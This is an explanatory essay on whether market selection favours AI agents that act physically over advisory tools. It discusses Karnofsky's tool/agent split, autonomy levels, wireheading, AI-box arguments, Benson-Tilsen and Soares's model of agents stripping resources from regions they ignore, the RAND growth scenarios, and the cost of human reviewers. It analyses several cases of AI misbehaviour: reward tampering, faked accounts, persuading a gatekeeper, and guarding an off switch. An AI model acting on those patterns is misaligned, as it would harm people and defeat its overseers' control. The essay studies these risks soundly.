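# Market selection and whether competitive pressure favours AI systems that act on the physical world

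## What does the question ask, and what do its terms mean?

Companies sell both map applications and driverless taxis. Both count as artificial intelligence in the ordinary sense, and both may calculate a route in much the same way. The difference is that the map application displays the route for a person to drive, while the taxi drives it itself.

One argument about the future of AI starts from this difference. People will pay more for the taxi than for the map because they want to arrive, and the same should hold for building, farming and manufacture. On this argument, competition will therefore fill the world with goal-directed systems that act on it, and push out systems that only inform a human. The prediction relies on market selection, the process by which designs that earn more attract funding, users and imitators, while others disappear. Researchers disagree about whether market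 selection favours systems that act, and about how dangerous the outcome would be if it did.

### Tools and agents

The usual distinction between AI systems that act and those that only advise comes from Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why GiveWell did not recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the risks of advanced AI. He objected, among other things, that the institute assumed a very capable AI would act for itself. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, displays the best one, and lets the user change the settings and look at another.

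He then wrote out the difference as a procedure in two steps:

1. Calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given the existing data D.
2. In a tool, summarise the calculation for the user: what A is, what it would probably lead to along the way, and which other actions score well. In an agent, execute A.

For a mapping program, A is a route, P might be a short journey time, and D is the road network plus the traffic reports. Only the second step differs, where the program either displays A or executes it. Karnofsky argued that programmers can choose display wherever they can separate the two steps, which he thought they could do in most or all modern software. IBM's quiz program Watson gave its own answers on *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have listed its candidate answers with their scores. Karnofsky expected that a far more capable AI could also display its results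 instead of acting on them, and that this would make it much safer because nothing in its instructions would give it a reason to mislead the user. He said he was less sure that intelligence always divides so neatly into steps.

The formula needs some adjustment for current systems. It describes a single decision, whereas a deployed system often makes hundreds in a row, and each action changes the data for the next calculation. So a tool AI is a system that informs, predicts or recommends and leaves every action to a person, and an AI agent is a system that takes actions itself, over several steps, to bring about a result that someone has set for it. Nor do today's large language models contain one block of code for calculating and another for executing. The separation has moved to the permissions around the model. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, contrasts a language model that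 can draft a letter or recommend a stock with an agent that can send the email or make the trade, because software connects it to a mail account or an exchange. (Engineers call these connections "tools", which is unfortunate: a tool in their sense is often what turns a tool AI into an agent.)

"Agent" has no single accepted definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, note that OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition depends on whether the language model directs its own process. A system could meet either definition without touching a physical object.

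A tool AI always has a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve or carry out each action before it takes effect. An agent can have one too. For example, a shopping agent might wait for a person to click before every purchase.

### Advising, pursuing goals and moving matter

Discussions of tools and agents often conflate whether a system advises or acts with whether it has goals and whether its effects are digital or physical. Familiar machines show that these properties can vary independently.

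| System | Who takes the action? | How goal-directed is it? | What changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map application | The user | Hardly at all | Nothing until the user drives |
| Thermostat | The device | Hardly at all | The temperature of a room |
| Trading program | The program | Depends on the design | Entries in accounts |
| AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go | The program | Strongly, within one game | Stones on a simulated board |
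| Sales chatbot that can only talk | The customer | Possibly strongly | The customer's decision |
| Driverless taxi | The car | Strongly, within driving | The position of a car and its passengers |

Goal-directed behaviour here means behaviour that keeps steering toward an outcome and adapts when obstacles appear. A thermostat acts on the physical world but barely qualifies, because it can only switch the boiler on and off. If someone leaves a window open in winter, it keeps heating. The definition leaves open whether anything like a human wish lies behind the behaviour. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) similarly hold in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that a robot may cross a room and do complex work there without having beliefs about the room like a person's.

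The trading program is the opposite case from the thermostat. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel see a big difference between an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades and one that executes transactions worth millions. The second can ruin a pension fund with almost no direct physical effect.

The chatbot is hard to classify. It is a tool by the definition above, because the customer makes every purchase. But if it changes its pitch after each refusal until the customer gives in, it is steering toward an outcome, namely the customer's decision to buy. Karnofsky's case for the safety of tools rested on their having no stake in what the user decides, and removing a system's power to act does not guarantee that.

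Acting on the physical world means changing matter, either directly through machines or indirectly through software and people who carry out the system's plans. An AI that orders the steel, books the crew and schedules the cranes is acting on the physical world even if it operates no machinery itself. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call an environment "mediated" when the system affects the outside world only through human intermediaries. They distinguish mediated environments from simulated ones and from physical ones, where the machine handles objects itself. There is no sharp line between mediated action and advice. A driver who weighs each of a navigation app's suggestions is using a tool, but one who follows every instruction without checking it has handed over most of the decision.

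### Matters of degree

Since most real systems sit somewhere between map and taxi, researchers have started to grade them. Three measures recur.

Autonomy is the extent to which a system operates without a person's involvement. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels, each named after the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The paper illustrates the levels with a single request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and a single agent whose model and software stay fixed.

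- At the first level the user plans the research, and the agent suggests search queries or summarises a report on demand.
- At the second the agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed systems, sets its minimum for inclusion here.
- At the third the agent plans and executes while the user comments, and the user may have no way of taking over directly.

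They conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A seller can therefore offer the same model at several levels of autonomy and find out which one people buy.

Goal complexity concerns what sort of objective a system can handle. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose a scale that runs from having no goal, to pursuing a single goal directly, to breaking goals into many subgoals and ordering them, to a system generating its own goals without limit. One rough proxy is the length of the tasks a system can complete, measured by how long a person would need. Goal complexity differs from goal-directedness, and a high score is weak evidence that a system will persist in pursuing a goal. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place ChatGPT-3.5, the 2022 chatbot, above AlphaGo because it could respond sensibly to a wide range of complicated requests. But the chatbot stopped after answering, while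 AlphaGo kept adapting to its opponent's moves until the game was over.

A system's action space is the set of actions it can take in the world. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, measured it through the software that connects agents to outside services, collecting 177,436 such connections published between November 2024 and February 2026. He sorted them into those that let an agent read data, those that help it analyse data, and those that let it change something. The last group grew from 27% to 65% of usage over the period, mainly because of general-purpose connections that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. He estimated usage from downloads, which do not show how often agents used the connections. About 90% of the usage was in software development and related work, so the shift from reading to acting has so far had little to do with moving physical objects.

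One machine can also score high on some measures and low on others. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate a Waymo driverless car above ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy, goal complexity and effect on its surroundings, but below it on generality, the range of tasks it can do. A market could therefore fill with machines that act physically and independently but are each good at only one job. Such a market would be very different from one full of general-purpose agents with long-term plans of their own, and evidence for the first is not automatically evidence for the second.

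### Selection among products

The idea of selection comes from biology but applies more widely. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions: individuals differ, the different types survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents in the traits responsible for those rates. When all three hold, the successful types become more common. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) reports that theorists still generally accept this as a fair summary, though they disagree about matters such as the role of random drift. It adds that variation must be limited, because if each copy differed wildly from its original, nothing that worked would last long enough to build on.

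None of these conditions requires genes, but applying them to AI means specifying what varies, what gets copied and what counts as dying out. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry "Units and Levels of Selection" distinguishes the replicator, which is the thing copied, from the interactor, which interacts with its environment as a single unit and whose fate determines what gets copied. For AI, the interactor is the product a customer tries, such as a taxi ride, a warehouse robot or a coding assistant. The replicator is the design behind it, which includes the model's weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour), the code, the training recipe and the engineers' know-how.

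These products vary in price, reliability, hardware and how much they do without asking. A company can copy its own model weights exactly and at almost no cost, but rivals can copy its training recipe only roughly, by imitating it or hiring people who know it. A design drops out when customers leave, investors stop paying and the seller withdraws it. Unlike an extinct species, it can come back later if the file survives. Engineers also choose design changes by guessing what will sell, whereas biological mutation is blind.

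Market fitness is the rate at which a design gains money, users and copies relative to its rivals. A design can therefore lose most of the market while its own sales keep growing. Suppose that advising systems start with 90% of sales and grow by 10% a year, while acting systems start with 10% and grow by 50%. The ratio of acting to advising sales then rises by a factor of 1.5/1.1, or about 1.36, each year, and acting systems overtake after a little more than seven years. By then, sales of advising systems have nearly doubled. Acting systems can push advising systems out altogether only if the two compete for the same purchases, as when each extra taxi ride means one less person who needs a map.

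### The argument in five premises

The argument from market selection is easier to examine in separate steps.

- **P1.** People pay for AI because of results in the world, many of them physical.
- **P2.** A system that acts delivers these results better or more cheaply than one that advises.
- **P3.** Markets multiply whatever delivers more.
- **P4.** Acting well over long tasks takes goal-directed behaviour.
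- **P5.** Goal-directed behaviour that arises through this kind of selection is not reliably safe.

P1 alone does not show that an AI system must itself act on the physical world, because someone who wants a bridge can hire a crew that takes advice from software. The step from advising to acting depends on P2. P3 extends the argument from individual buyers' preferences to a trend across all the products on sale. "More" has to mean more for whoever pays, since harm to a bystander does not affect the seller's revenue unless a court or a regulator intervenes.

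P4 introduces goals. If it is false, P1 to P3 could all hold and the result might be many extremely capable systems without goals. P5 introduces the danger by claiming that a process which rewards results gives no assurance that the systems it favours will stay within the limits people set and accept correction.

The full conclusion requires all five premises. A reader who gave each premise an 80% chance, and treated them as independent, would give all five together about a 33% chance. The premises are probably not independent, so this figure only illustrates how a conclusion can be doubtful even when each premise is plausible. Weaker conclusions can hold even if one of the premises is false, and P1 to P3 alone would matter a great deal to professional drivers.

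By 2012, Karnofsky had heard a related argument from people who said developers would build agents to gain power before rival teams did. He did not try to refute them, but replied that if they were right, the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. The five premises are harder to answer this way because they require only ordinary customers who prefer the taxi, not a reckless developer.

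Karnofsky argued in 2012 that tool mode should be the default picture of advanced AI, because nearly all software already worked that way. Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will beat tools both commercially and in intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in "Aren't AIs just tools?", from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that AIs tend to become more driven as companies train them to be more effective, whether or not anyone wants docile tools. Dan Hendrycks, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), applies the conditions for natural selection to AI agents. Others expect specialisation, with large predictive models doing most of the reasoning and agents using the results. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a deliberate design choice. An opposing camp accepts that markets select among AI systems but thinks that buyers, courts,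 insurers and regulators favour obedient and well-controlled ones.

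## Why would people keep paying for AI that changes the physical world?

Some people doubt that a very capable AI would care about the physical world. It might care only about its reward signal, the score that training teaches it to raise, and do nothing more once it had learned to set that score directly. Or it might care only about mathematics and prove theorems in a data centre. Either system would presumably leave everyone else alone. If advanced AI generally turned out this way, P1 could be true, but no AI would supply the roads and harvests people wanted.

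The usual reply is that nobody would keep such a system for long:

1. A developer trains a system and puts it to work on something a customer wants, such as running a warehouse.
2. The system finds a way to raise its reward without moving any boxes, or it spends its time on number theory.
3. The customer sees that the boxes have not moved and stops paying.
4. The developer discards the system or retrains it, and tries again.
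5. Eventually a system moves the boxes, and the developer copies and sells that one.

The reply holds even if most designs are useless. If nine training runs in ten produced an inert system, a developer would need ten attempts on average to get a working one, and customers would see only that one. The reply still assumes that working designs exist, that developers can afford to keep trying, and that customers can tell when a system has failed them.

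### Wireheading

A system is wireheading when it raises its own reward signal directly instead of achieving what its designers meant the signal to measure. Animals do it too, and Tomasik (2014) gives drug addiction as an example. Someone who cares more about the next dose than about food or sex is less likely to leave descendants, so if a drug is common enough in the environment, evolution will eventually favour organisms that do not find it very rewarding. When Tomasik asked the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber whether AIs would wirehead, Schmidhuber pointed out that those that did not would survive. AIs survive in a market if customers keep paying for them.

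Tomasik suspects that there may be few reward-tampering systems for selection to weed out. Very simple learners do not know how to tamper with their reward. They can stumble into something similar, like a light-seeking robot that presses itself against a lightbulb for ever, but then they are merely stuck. A system with a model of the world, and with goals about that world, might work out how to tamper and still decline. It will tamper if it judges the plan by the score it would have afterwards, but not if it judges the plan by its present goals, because it will foresee that tampering would stop it pursuing them. He calls the argument speculative, and he had heard of real AIs that did wirehead.

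Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, reaches the opposite conclusion about systems that people design. His example is a sliding-block puzzle with eight numbered tiles on a three-by-three grid. A program scores 100 for putting the tiles in order, minus one for each move, so the best score from a position two moves from the solution is 98. Menezes then lets the program replace the scoring rule with a constant, infinity. No sequence of moves can beat that, so the program does this, leaves the tiles where they are and never does anything again. He argues that any designed superintelligence will eventually find this option, since by definition it can defeat any lock a human puts on the rule.

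The value of the replacement depends on which rule scores it. It is worth infinity under the new rule, but under the old rule it leaves the tiles out of order, which is worth −1 if the rewrite counts as a move, and the program would do far better to solve the puzzle. Menezes assumes without argument that the system judges by the new rule, which it does not have yet. Systems that judge by the old rule and systems that judge by the new one both seem possible.

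Even if Menezes is right that a designed superintelligence would become inert, market selection could make that little reassurance. He contrasts designed systems with evolved ones, whose implicit goal is to persist because lineages that fail to persist disappear. He does not discuss markets, but if buyers drop inert products and developers copy active ones, this would supply at least some of the pressure that designed systems lack. However, a system that went inert after five profitable years would still have been well worth buying. It is also much less clear that market pressure would give a product a drive to persist. Menezes doubts that artificial evolution would do so, because its programs persist by solving problems that people set for them, and commercial products persist in much the same way.

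The selection reply has a weakness in its third step, because customers can only reject the failures they notice. They would soon catch a warehouse robot that switches off its camera and reports a perfect day. But a bookkeeping system that learns to produce accounts that only look right could keep its customers for years, even though it has also raised its score without doing the job. So customers are much more likely to weed out AI that does nothing than AI that does something other than what they think they are paying for.

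### "Safe, but useless"

Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument about confinement in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say developers could easily stop an AI from affecting the world by burying its computers in a dozen metres of concrete and letting nobody near them. Such an AI would be "safe, but useless". Developers want cures and inventions from their systems, and on this view any channel that can deliver an invention can also deliver harm.

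They illustrate this with an AI that is allowed to talk to only one person, Alice. For the AI to produce technology that no human could have invented, Alice will have to do many things she does not fully understand, and the AI will then be acting on the physical world through her. This requires no manipulation, because Alice carries out the AI's plans willingly to get the technology. Readers often take the example as a warning that a clever AI could talk its gatekeeper into releasing it. Yudkowsky believes that too, and once won a $20 bet by doing it in a role-play, but the argument does not depend on it.

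Demand for physical results does not by itself favour AI agents over tool AI. Whether agents are favoured depends on P2, and in particular on how much it costs to have Alice check each step.

A confined AI system can still be useful if people can check its output without trusting it, so "safe, but useless" describes only one end of a range. The clearest example comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He developed the proof with an internal version of the company's Claude model and wrote it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The formal proof runs to about 17 million lines, according to the International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and the Fields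 medallist James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands it. Even so, two Lean organisations certified the proof of the classical hypothesis within a day.

Alice can understand very little of a proof and still have good reason to rely on it. But she must know that the theorem at the top of the file is the one she cares about, and the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explained that Lean cannot confirm this. Nothing suggests that Anthropic kept Claude confined while it worked, but a confined system could have sent out the same file. There is no equivalent of Lean for a new drug or alloy. Yudkowsky and Soares' argument is stronger here, because someone has to make the drug or alloy and try it.

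### Is there a market for pure mathematics?

If theorem-proving is a useful product, developers might keep an AI that did nothing else. Axiom, a start-up that builds theorem-proving AI, raised $200 million from investors in March 2026 at a valuation of $1.6 billion. By May its proofs had reached peer-reviewed journals, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), which names Harmonic as another company in the same business.

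Most of this money seems to be a bet on the proofs' practical uses. SiliconANGLE's *Verifiable AI startup Axiom raises $200M to prove AI-generated code is safe* (2026) says the company aims to ensure that the large volume of software written by AI is secure and accurate. Sacra's *Axiom Math*, an investment-research profile, reports that Axiom had no revenue in early 2026 and that investors had customers in quantitative finance in mind. The funding is therefore better evidence of what investors expect people to buy than of what anyone has bought. Another start-up, Lanyon AI (2026), announced $10.6 million for a system that proves theorems and generates code with mathematical guarantees. Its first target industries are aerospace, propulsion and nuclear energy, where abstract reasoning leads quite directly to physical results.

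The Riemann hypothesis is a harder case for P1, because it has no immediate practical applications, as the International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* noted. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a $1 million prize for a proof, but it has not decided whether to pay for one that relied so heavily on AI. Still, the system that helped prove the hypothesis was a version of Claude, which Anthropic sells for many other purposes.

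Theorem-proving companies sell skill at mathematics, which is also quite different from caring about nothing else. An AI that cared only about mathematics would be a fine product as long as its interests matched the customer's, but a poor one if the customer wanted a payroll program checked and it kept working on number theory instead.

None of this contradicts P1, which claims only that many of the results people pay for are physical. But abstract and digital work can evidently attract a lot of money without any machine moving. Stein's finding that agent connections mostly serve software work is consistent with this. The observation that confined or idle systems do not sell is therefore not enough to show that competition will fill the world with AI that acts physically.

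### What the buyer wants and what the system pursues

The buyer's purpose also differs from the system's. A farmer pays for a weather forecast to help keep hay dry, but the forecasting model has no goal concerning hay. Its developers trained it to reduce the error in its predictions, and the farmer decides how to use them. The purchase is evidence about the farmer's goals and doesn't show that the model shares them.

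The same gap exists in biology, where selection has operated for far longer. Evolution favoured whatever led to more offspring, but Tomasik points out that it did not produce animals that aim directly at reproduction. Humans want food, company, status and sex, and they often use birth control. These wants led to reproduction often enough in the past, but they can stop doing so when circumstances change. Selection among AI products could likewise favour systems that reliably produce physical results, whatever those systems are trying to achieve, if anything. The selection reply establishes that a surviving product must be useful for something, but the argument still needs P4 to establish that the product has goals about the physical world.

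### Abstract goals and physical resources

This seems to leave some room for the original hope, since a system might do useful work for people and still have goals that lie entirely within mathematics or its own memory. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that such a system would still value physical things as means to its goals. Humans evolved above ground and have no particular feelings about what lies a hundred metres below it, but they dig enormous pit mines because they want metal goods. They don't eat silage, which is fermented grass, but they make a great deal of it to feed to cattle. In *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?* they argue that an AI with purely digital goals would similarly find uses for matter and energy, such as building and cooling more computers.

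Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined an extreme case in which a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis consumes the Earth to build supercomputers. The 2026 proof evidently didn't require this, but that is weak evidence against him, because his machine was free to seize what it needed, whereas Claude was working with a mathematician who chose the approach.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the intuition into a mathematical model. Their universe consists of *n* separate regions, each of which is in some state. An agent holds a stock of resources and divides it among the regions at every step, and the actions open to it in a region depend on what it has allocated there. Its utility is the sum of the values it places on the final state of each region:

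U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent carries out whichever feasible plan gives the highest total. It is indifferent to region *i* if Uᵢ stays the same whatever happens there. For example, a theorem-proving AI might value only the memory that stores its proofs and be indifferent to the region where people live.

The important case is a plan that pays for itself. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call it a "cheap lunch": the agent puts some resources into a region, keeps or recovers all of them, and gains something new. Building solar panels is the obvious example, since they cost energy at first and later return more. Let *u* be the best total that the agent can reach in the other regions without any additional resources, and *v* the total it can reach there with what the cheap lunch provides. Then:

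- If *v* > *u*, and the agent is indifferent to region *i*, every optimal plan extracts resources from region *i*.
- If the agent does care about the region, let Δ be the difference in value between the best and worst states the region could be in. Every optimal plan still extracts resources from it if *v* > *u* + Δ.

Suppose that *u* is 100 and *v* is 130. If the state of the human region makes a difference of at most 20 to an agent, the agent will still exploit it. If the difference could be as much as 40, the theorem no longer guarantees that it will. A little concern for people is therefore not enough to prevent exploitation, and the amount needed depends on what the agent could gain from their region.

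They also give a toy example, the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of *m* bits. The agent can burn a bit that is 0 or 1, which yields one unit of energy and ruins the bit permanently, or spend one unit to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible in every region except one, which it does not care about. If the other regions start with at least *m* zeros in total, every optimal plan burns all the bits in the neglected region, or all but one. A plan that leaves two or more bits there unburned can be improved. If a 0 remains elsewhere, the agent can burn one of the neglected bits and use the energy to turn that 0 into a 1. If no 0 remains elsewhere, the agent must have burned some bit there that it could have saved by burning two neglected bits instead. Giving the region some weight does not protect it either, because the agent then sets the region's bits to 1 or burns them, whatever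 arrangement its inhabitants would have preferred.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that such an agent would still have reason to take the Earth's resources even if the asteroid belt held more. Each square metre of land receives on the order of ten million joules of sunlight a day, and the agent would gain more by taking resources from both places than from one, unless the second took more resources to exploit than it yielded. The agent would trade with people only while trade gained it more than force would.

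These results depend on strong assumptions. The agent always finds the best plan, which would require near-omniscience in any realistic setting. The regions are independent, and extra resources never hinder the agent. The agent is also not part of the world it acts on, so the model can only crudely represent someone switching it off. The paper acknowledges most of this and adds that its model is not suited to predicting when an agent of limited ability would start to behave this way.

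The theorem also does not apply to some goals. A system with one theorem to prove, and enough computing power to prove it, can already reach its maximum, so *v* cannot exceed *u*. The pressure comes from goals that more resources would always advance, such as proving as many theorems as possible, and from goals that the system cannot achieve with its present resources, as in Minsky's example. Uncertainty could blur this distinction, since a system might use more computers to recheck a proof that could be wrong, but the model does not include uncertainty.

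The same reasoning makes it less clear that a wireheading system would be harmless. In Menezes's scenario, a superintelligence replaces its utility function with a constant. It then values all plans equally, so it has no more reason to do nothing than to do anything else. A system that instead cared how long its reward signal stayed high would have reason to secure its power supply and keep people away from the off switch.

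Buyers provide some protection against AI systems that pursue their own projects, for the same reason that they discard idle systems. A theorem-prover that ran up huge electricity bills this way would soon lose its customers. But this protection lasts only while buyers can see what the system is doing and can still turn it off.

### How large is the incentive?

In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2025) estimated how much people stand to gain from AI that acts for itself by comparing two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only assists people, while in Agent World it can replace them completely and be copied as needed. He calls these boundary scenarios and expects reality to fall between them.

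The difference comes down to what counts as labour. Let Y be the economy's output, K its physical capital, A the level of technology, L the number of human workers and N the number of AI agents. Then:

- Tool World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × L)^0.65
- Agent World: Y = K^0.35 × [A × (L + ωN)]^0.65

Here ω is the number of human workers one AI agent can replace, which Sytsma lets vary from 1 to 10. N grows with investment in computing hardware. AI also raises A by speeding up research. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive, while in Agent World the agents become researchers themselves. Since nobody knows the right values for most of these numbers, he ran the model 1,000 times with different combinations.

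| Scenario | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth | Average GDP in 2045, relative to no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

On average, Agent World grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World, with a median difference of 2.6 points. By 2045 its GDP is on average about 3.6 times that of Tool World. Tool World grows faster in about 2% of runs, when agents are few and inefficient, and then only by about 0.1 points a year.

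The average ratio of 3.6 is much higher than the ratio in a typical run, because in some runs Agent World ends up several orders of magnitude larger than Tool World. Compounding the median growth rates over twenty years makes Agent World about 1.7 times as large, and using the mean rates gives about 2.1.

Much of the gap also follows from the definitions. Human population growth, which slows from 0.7% to 0.5% a year in the model, limits the supply of labour in Tool World. Sytsma says the direction of the result is unsurprising for this reason. The definitions also put tools at a disadvantage because tools help ordinary workers only through the discoveries they help researchers make. Software that let one accountant do the work of two would not directly raise output in Tool World. In Agent World, AI agents substitute perfectly for people. If agents and people turned out to need each other,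 as studies of current AI suggest, the number of people would hold back Agent World too.

Agent World also assumes that the safety problem has been solved. It assumes that agents work reliably for human ends, cause no serious accidents and meet no political backlash, and that workers who lose their jobs move smoothly into other roles. Its result is closer to an upper bound on the benefits than to a forecast, and it cannot show that the benefits exceed the harm.

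The model also doesn't isolate physical action. In a footnote, Sytsma explains that AI labour includes the computers, robot hardware and sensors it needs. An agent that replaces a lawyer and a robot that replaces a bricklayer enter the equation in the same way. The 3.8 points measure the value of replacing human labour of every kind, and would be the same if most of the gain came from desk work.

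Other forecasts vary enormously. Shenk (2026), in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, found published estimates of AI's addition to annual growth over the next decade ranging from 0.1% to 30%. In a survey quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), economists and AI experts predicted that if AI capabilities advanced extremely fast by 2030, annual growth would be 3.5% by 2050, compared with 2.4% in 2025. The survey and the RAND model cover different periods and conditions, but Agent World's 5.8% is clearly towards the optimistic side of economists' expectations. One reason for caution in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* is that electrification, cars and personal computers all took decades after widespread adoption to raise productivity.

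### Does a richer economy mean a richer firm?

Even if Agent World were several times richer, no company could choose between the two worlds. Sytsma weighs them as a planner for the whole economy would, but market selection works through firms that compare their own costs and revenues.

A gain for the whole economy is neither necessary nor sufficient for a firm to want AI agents. Suppose a haulage company pays $80,000 a year for a driver, and a machine could move the same loads for $60,000. The company has a reason to switch even if GDP never changes. If its rivals switch too, they will probably have to pass most of the saving on to customers, and a company that kept its drivers might then have to cut its prices below its costs. Now suppose an AI agent discovers a better way to make cement, which every cement company can copy within a month. GDP may rise a good deal while the agent's owner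 earns very little.

This matters especially for the RAND estimate, because so much of its growth comes from research. In the simulations, economies gain only marginally when agents make up less than a quarter of the research workforce. Very high growth comes when the share passes 90%, which no ordinary firm could achieve through its own purchases.

Sytsma calculates that a planner should prefer Tool World if its greater safety, or some other advantage outside the model, were worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the GDP of 2025, with the lower figure applying to the most risk-averse planner. He calls this a low bar if the risk is human extinction. A firm deciding whether to sell an agent has little reason to make that calculation, since most of the harm from a catastrophe would be an externality, falling on people outside the sale. The firm may therefore want to deploy agents when a planner would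 refuse, just as it may neglect a socially valuable discovery that it cannot charge for.

Yudkowsky and Soares point to a more mundane incentive that does affect firms, which is that an AI can generate more profit if it has access to a customer's email and the web. Their examples in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* are Microsoft and Apple products that read messages, photos and calendars. These examples support the claim that sellers profit from giving AI more access, but they are all digital. Whether the same holds for machines that move matter depends on how much buyers spend on robots. The haulage company would be choosing between a machine that drives and a human driver with better software, and that choice depends on how much the driver adds to the cost of each load.

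## What does it cost to keep a human between the AI and the action?

The haulage company's driver is an unusually expensive human in the loop, because someone has to sit in the cab for the whole journey. Most reviewers cost far less. An office worker who approves refunds that an AI system proposes might spend a minute on each. If that were the whole cost, P2 would look weak, because a tool plus a quick check would do nearly as well as an agent. But Gwern argues that the check becomes more costly as the AI improves, even if it takes no longer.

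### The slowest step

Gwern's economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much a program gains when they speed up one part of it. Let *p* be the share of a job's time that the improvement affects, and *s* the factor by which that part speeds up. The whole job then speeds up by

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a job takes 100 minutes, including 10 in which a person approves the result, and AI cuts the other 90 minutes to 1. Then *p* is 0.9 and *s* is 90, so the job takes 11 minutes and runs about 9.1 times as fast. Even if the AI did its part instantly, the approval would take 10 minutes, so the job can never run more than 10 times as fast.

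Before the AI was introduced, dropping the approval would have cut the job from 100 minutes to 90, and few managers would have risked a serious mistake for that. Afterwards, dropping it would cut the job from 11 minutes to 1. Approval still takes 10 minutes, but that is now 91% of the total time.

Gwern applies this to high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounted for half the delay in each decision, the firm could at most double its trading speed, however good its program became. He thinks no firm could stay profitable with many humans in that loop. He is therefore not very surprised that Knight Capital, a trading firm, lost more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012 because of faulty software. With so few people involved, it can be hard to find the problem and step in before the losses mount.

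Trading is close to the best case for his argument, because a trade that arrives second may be worth nothing. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out that an agent's value to one buyer can depend on which agents other buyers have. If one trading firm drops its human reviewers, its rivals lose more by keeping theirs. In many other kinds of work, an hour's delay does little harm, whatever rivals do.

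Amdahl's law also measures how long one job takes from start to finish, but many buyers care more about how many jobs they can finish in a day. An insurer's AI can start on the next claim while someone approves the last one. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each claim approves six an hour, and an insurer that wants sixty can hire ten reviewers. Human review therefore adds to the insurer's wage bill without limiting how many claims it can process.

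The wage bill can still matter a lot. If people's time costs $1 a minute, the 100-minute job originally cost $100. If the AI costs $1 a job to run, a firm that spends 10 minutes of a reviewer's time on approval pays $11 a job, while a rival without reviewers pays $1. That is a large difference if they sell the same thing. But if each job also needs $200 of materials, the two firms pay $211 and $201, and the reviewer adds only 5%.

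Removing human approval often saves little in physical work, because the slowest or most expensive step is often physical. Concrete takes weeks to reach full strength, crops take a season, and steel costs money whoever orders it. In trading, removing approval saves much more because approval can be the slowest step. Driving is an exception among physical tasks, because a person can approve a route in advance but not each touch of the brake. A haulage company therefore has to pay someone for the whole journey or do without a driver.

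An agent can win customers without matching the quality of a tool whose output a person reviews. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues describe demand for agents as derived demand, because people use software to compile gas grill prices only for the outcome. The researchers expect people to use agents either to make better decisions or to get decisions of similar or lower quality with far less effort. An agent that chose a slightly worse grill could therefore still outsell a tool that made the customer compare twenty grills.

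### When is a reviewer worth paying for?

Since firms employ reviewers to catch mistakes, they have to weigh the cost of a review against the losses it prevents. The following rule is only an illustration and does not come from the literature. A firm that considers only its own average costs should drop the reviewer when

review cost > error rate × share of errors caught × loss per error

The right-hand side is the average loss that a review prevents per job. The cost of a review includes the reviewer's pay and any cost of waiting. Suppose that a review costs $20, the AI makes a mistake in 2% of jobs, and the reviewer catches half of those mistakes.

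| Loss per error | Value of one review | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $10 | Drop the reviewer |
| $2,000 | $20 | Either |
| $100,000 | $1,000 | Keep the reviewer |

The AI performs equally well in all three rows, and so does the reviewer. The firm drops the reviewer in the first row but keeps one in the last because an unnoticed mistake has worse consequences there.

The first tasks to lose their reviewers should therefore be ones where mistakes cost little or are easy to undo. Editing code is a better candidate than building walls, because programmers can usually restore the previous version of a file, while a wall that falls on someone does harm that can't be reversed. If better AI cut the error rate from 2% to 0.2%, the break-even loss would rise from $2,000 to $20,000, and the firm would drop reviewers from more serious jobs.

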